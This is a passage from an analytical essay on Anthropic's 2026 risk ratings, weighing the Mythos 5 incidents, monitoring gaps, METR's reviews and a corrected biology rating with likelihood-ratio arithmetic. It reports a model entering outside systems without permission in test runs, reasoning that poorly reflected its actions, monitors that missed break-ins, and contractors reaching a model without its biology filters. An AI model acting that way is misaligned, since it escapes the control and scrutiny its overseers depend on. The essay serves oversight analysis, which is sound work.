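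Several of the premises assume that misaligned models would reveal their misalignment in their written reasoning, but the evidence on written reasoning is less favourable. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that it was not, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. This suggests that its written reasoning was an unreliable guide to why it acted, though it does not prove that the model was deliberately hiding anything.

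The alignment assessment did even worse, because Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. This makes it less likely that the same methods would catch something more dangerous, though persistent hostile aims might be easier to detect than recklessness in one unusual setting. The incidents therefore weaken the claim about context-dependent misalignment more than the claim about pervasive misalignment.

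Mowshowitz bases his main objection on the same failure. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a model behaving very badly. He replied that the company had not noticed its own three break-ins among 141,006 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted a search, and asked, "are you sure you would notice?" He assumes that all of those runs had open internet access, which is probably an overestimate, but his objection depends only on the break-ins and the delay in noticing them.

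His objection matters even if no model can hide. In the table above, a 10% chance of hiding gave a likelihood ratio of 7.1, assuming the search would catch 95% of misaligned models that couldn't hide. If it would catch only 60% of them, the ratio falls to 2.2, and the reader's belief in misalignment after a clean search rises from 1.5% to 4.8%. Anthropic's best reply is that the break-ins happened in tests, where it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts. It could reasonably claim to be better at noticing misbehaviour where it monitors more closely, but it would need a measured detection rate to show this.

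Anthropic chose its August rating before it knew much of this. It still described its three known cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute had described its tests of Mythos 5 in a report on 4 August, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. Greater uncertainty was a sensible reason to raise the rating then. The later findings justify a further update, unless Anthropic had already allowed for them in the August increase.

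### Numbers for the words

Anthropic gave no probability for either "very low" or "low". It defines risk as expected harm, so a numerical rating would also need a unit, such as expected deaths per year. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 0.001% chance of a billion deaths both come to 10,000 expected deaths. For simplicity, the calculations below treat the rating as the probability of one kind of catastrophe in a year.

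Suppose the risk is 0.01% a year if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it is flawed. If we also assign a yearly risk to each of the two labels, we can calculate how much the company doubted its argument before and after the incidents, and how strong it thought the new evidence was.

| Meaning of the change | Doubt about the argument before | Doubt afterwards | Implied likelihood ratio against the argument |
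|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1.8% | 20% | 13 |
| 0.3% to 1% | 5.8% | 20% | 4 |
| 0.9% to 1.1% | 18% | 22% | 1.3 |

The same one-word change could therefore mean that the incidents were strong evidence or that they hardly mattered. In the earlier illustration for the Hugging Face incident, the ratio against a claim of low catastrophic risk was 3, though a sceptic could defend 10. Those figures fit the middle row best.

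Anthropic's two statements are compatible on this reading. If "likely" means 80%, there is an 80% chance that the argument is sound and the risk is 0.01%, and a 20% chance that it is flawed and the risk is 5%. The total is about 1%, so the argument can probably support "very low" while the overall risk is "low". However, the earlier ratings should have included the same doubt. If Anthropic's estimate before the incidents was 0.3%, it must have been about 94% confident in its argument, which seems high for an argument that depends so heavily on models being unable to hide.

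Whether raising the rating by one step was right depends on the starting estimate. If "very low" means 0.1% to 1% and "low" means 1% to 10%, a likelihood ratio of 3 moves any estimate above about 0.4% into the higher band. An estimate of 0.1% would rise to only 0.27% and stay "very low". Raising the rating one step is coherent if Anthropic's estimate had been in the upper part of "very low", as the words "not negligible" and the April increase suggest.

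Coherence also requires that uneventful periods lower the estimate. If Anthropic had thought there was a 10% chance of such incidents, and would have raised its estimate from 0.3% to 1% after them, then a period without them should have lowered the estimate to 0.22%. Otherwise it would have expected its estimate to rise on average, and should have started higher. A rating expressed in words would not show a drop from 0.30% to 0.22%.

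### The dispute inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the change, according to a review of the draft by an instance of Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that the company gave the model access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The review, produced after 24 minutes, described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

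The model's review called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but described one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also said that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so some evaluations had leaked into the training data. This weakens the alignment assessment, because a model that has trained on a test may pass it without being safer. Anthropic had also redacted a whole incident that the review described as among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail had there been more time.

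The praise is weak evidence, since both a sound model and a misaligned one would have reason to call an assessment of itself fair. The criticisms are stronger evidence because people at Anthropic checked them against the records.

A one-word rating leaves out most of what readers could learn from the dispute. If half of the senior staff thought the risk was 0.3% and half thought it was 2%, the average would be 1.15%. Readers would have good reason to trust that figure less than if everyone had agreed on it. Anthropic could publish the range of its staff's estimates without naming anyone.

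### METR's reviews

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues gave METR's view of the misalignment section. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

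How long a low rating lasts depends on the reason for it. The table shows two hypothetical ways to reach a risk of 0.1%.

| | Low risk because models are aligned | Low risk because models are not capable enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that nobody stops it | 20% | 50% |
| Risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
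| Risk if the second chance becomes 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

A more capable model leaves the risk in the left column unchanged but multiplies the risk in the right column by 50. If METR is correct, the August rating is weak evidence about later models. By September, Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which the rating did not cover.

Earlier in the year, METR had also agreed with a rating while rejecting the evidence for it. In February, Anthropic gave a "very low" rating to the risk that its models would automate research and development, which could dangerously speed up progress in AI or other fields. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating had it seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it,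 along with months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated research in an important field.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five people at first chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, the final count was 15 people who chose the lowest answer and one who never answered the question directly.

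People who thought the chance was 1% and people who thought it was 40% would have given the same answer, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1 and the survey couldn't distinguish them. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people state any percentage. It also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. That procedure can correct mistakes that make the risk look too high, but not too low.

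METR also pointed out that the survey question was about the wrong event. Models could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. Research might then speed up enormously without being fully automated, so Anthropic's threat model could come true even if every employee had answered correctly.

For its November review of the August section on automated research, METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so its agreement that the risk was low counts for more than the October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues described as relatively lightweight. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.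 Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

### The corrected biology rating

In August, Anthropic also raised a risk rating it had published. In February, it had rated the risk that its models would help someone produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It now says the risk in February was "low", because its biology filters had been off on contractors' platforms at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that its February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

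The correction did not result from a failed prediction. Nobody found clear misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is consistent with a higher rating for February, because the rating describes what could have happened given the state of the safeguards, and a safeguard can be off without any harm resulting.

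The absence of a catastrophe was very weak evidence about which rating was better. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, it favours "very low" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.009. Inspecting the safeguards was far more informative, because it showed that an assumption behind the February rating was false.

The new rating is a kind of hindcast, since Anthropic applied what it knew in August to the situation in February. Anyone scoring the company's forecasts should still use the original rating, because if developers could replace old forecasts with corrected ones, their records would always look better than their forecasts were. Anthropic made it possible to compare the two ratings by disclosing the change.

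The correction also gives a rough idea of how often the company's assessments contain an important mistake. Anthropic corrected one of the February report's four ratings within six months because of a false assumption. The 95% interval for the underlying rate is very wide, from 0.6% to 81%, and the ratings are not fully independent because they came from the same company. But even 0.6% is higher than what many people would call a "very low" risk, so readers can't ignore the chance of such mistakes.

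Anthropic similarly wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. A second one had already occurred on the same platforms. After an outside tip in April, the company discovered that a few contractors had obtained an API key, a credential that gave them direct access to its models. They used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not flagged it.

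### A claim that later events could contradict

The premise that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm is a good candidate for rewriting, because a catastrophe is not the only thing that can test it. Its argument assumes that monitors would notice dangerous behaviour in time. One version, with invented figures, would be:

> During 2027, Anthropic's monitors will flag within 24 hours at least 90% of runs in which one of its models enters an outside computer system without permission.

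The event here is an unauthorised entry, whatever the model's motive. Anthropic would also have to publish the number of runs it monitored and keep the definition fixed until the end of the year. Its August report shows why a fixed definition matters. An earlier threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so the same evidence might have counted against the company under the old wording.

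There may be few real break-ins to test the claim against, and those that nobody notices would never be counted. An outside evaluator could therefore plant 50 realistic cases without telling the monitoring staff when. The table compares the claimed rate of 90% with a rival estimate of 70%.

| Planted cases flagged within 24 hours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 336 to 1 in favour of 90% |
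| 40 of 50 | 2.5 to 1 in favour of 70% |
| 35 of 50 | 2,171 to 1 in favour of 70% |

Any real break-in that was discovered would also count as evidence. One that the monitors missed for more than a day would be three times as probable at the 70% rate as at the 90% rate, and offsetting it would take more than four prompt detections. All four of Anthropic's break-ins in 2026 went unnoticed for far longer than a day, but they happened before the new monitors were in place, so they are better evidence about the old system.

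Passing this test would not show that a model is free of hidden aims, and a monitor that notices break-ins might still miss subtle sabotage. But a failure would directly affect the rating. If monitors miss 30% of dangerous behaviour instead of 10%, and staff can stop only what the monitors flag, three times as much harm gets through. In Anthropic's formula, that would triple the risk from both known and context-dependent misalignment.
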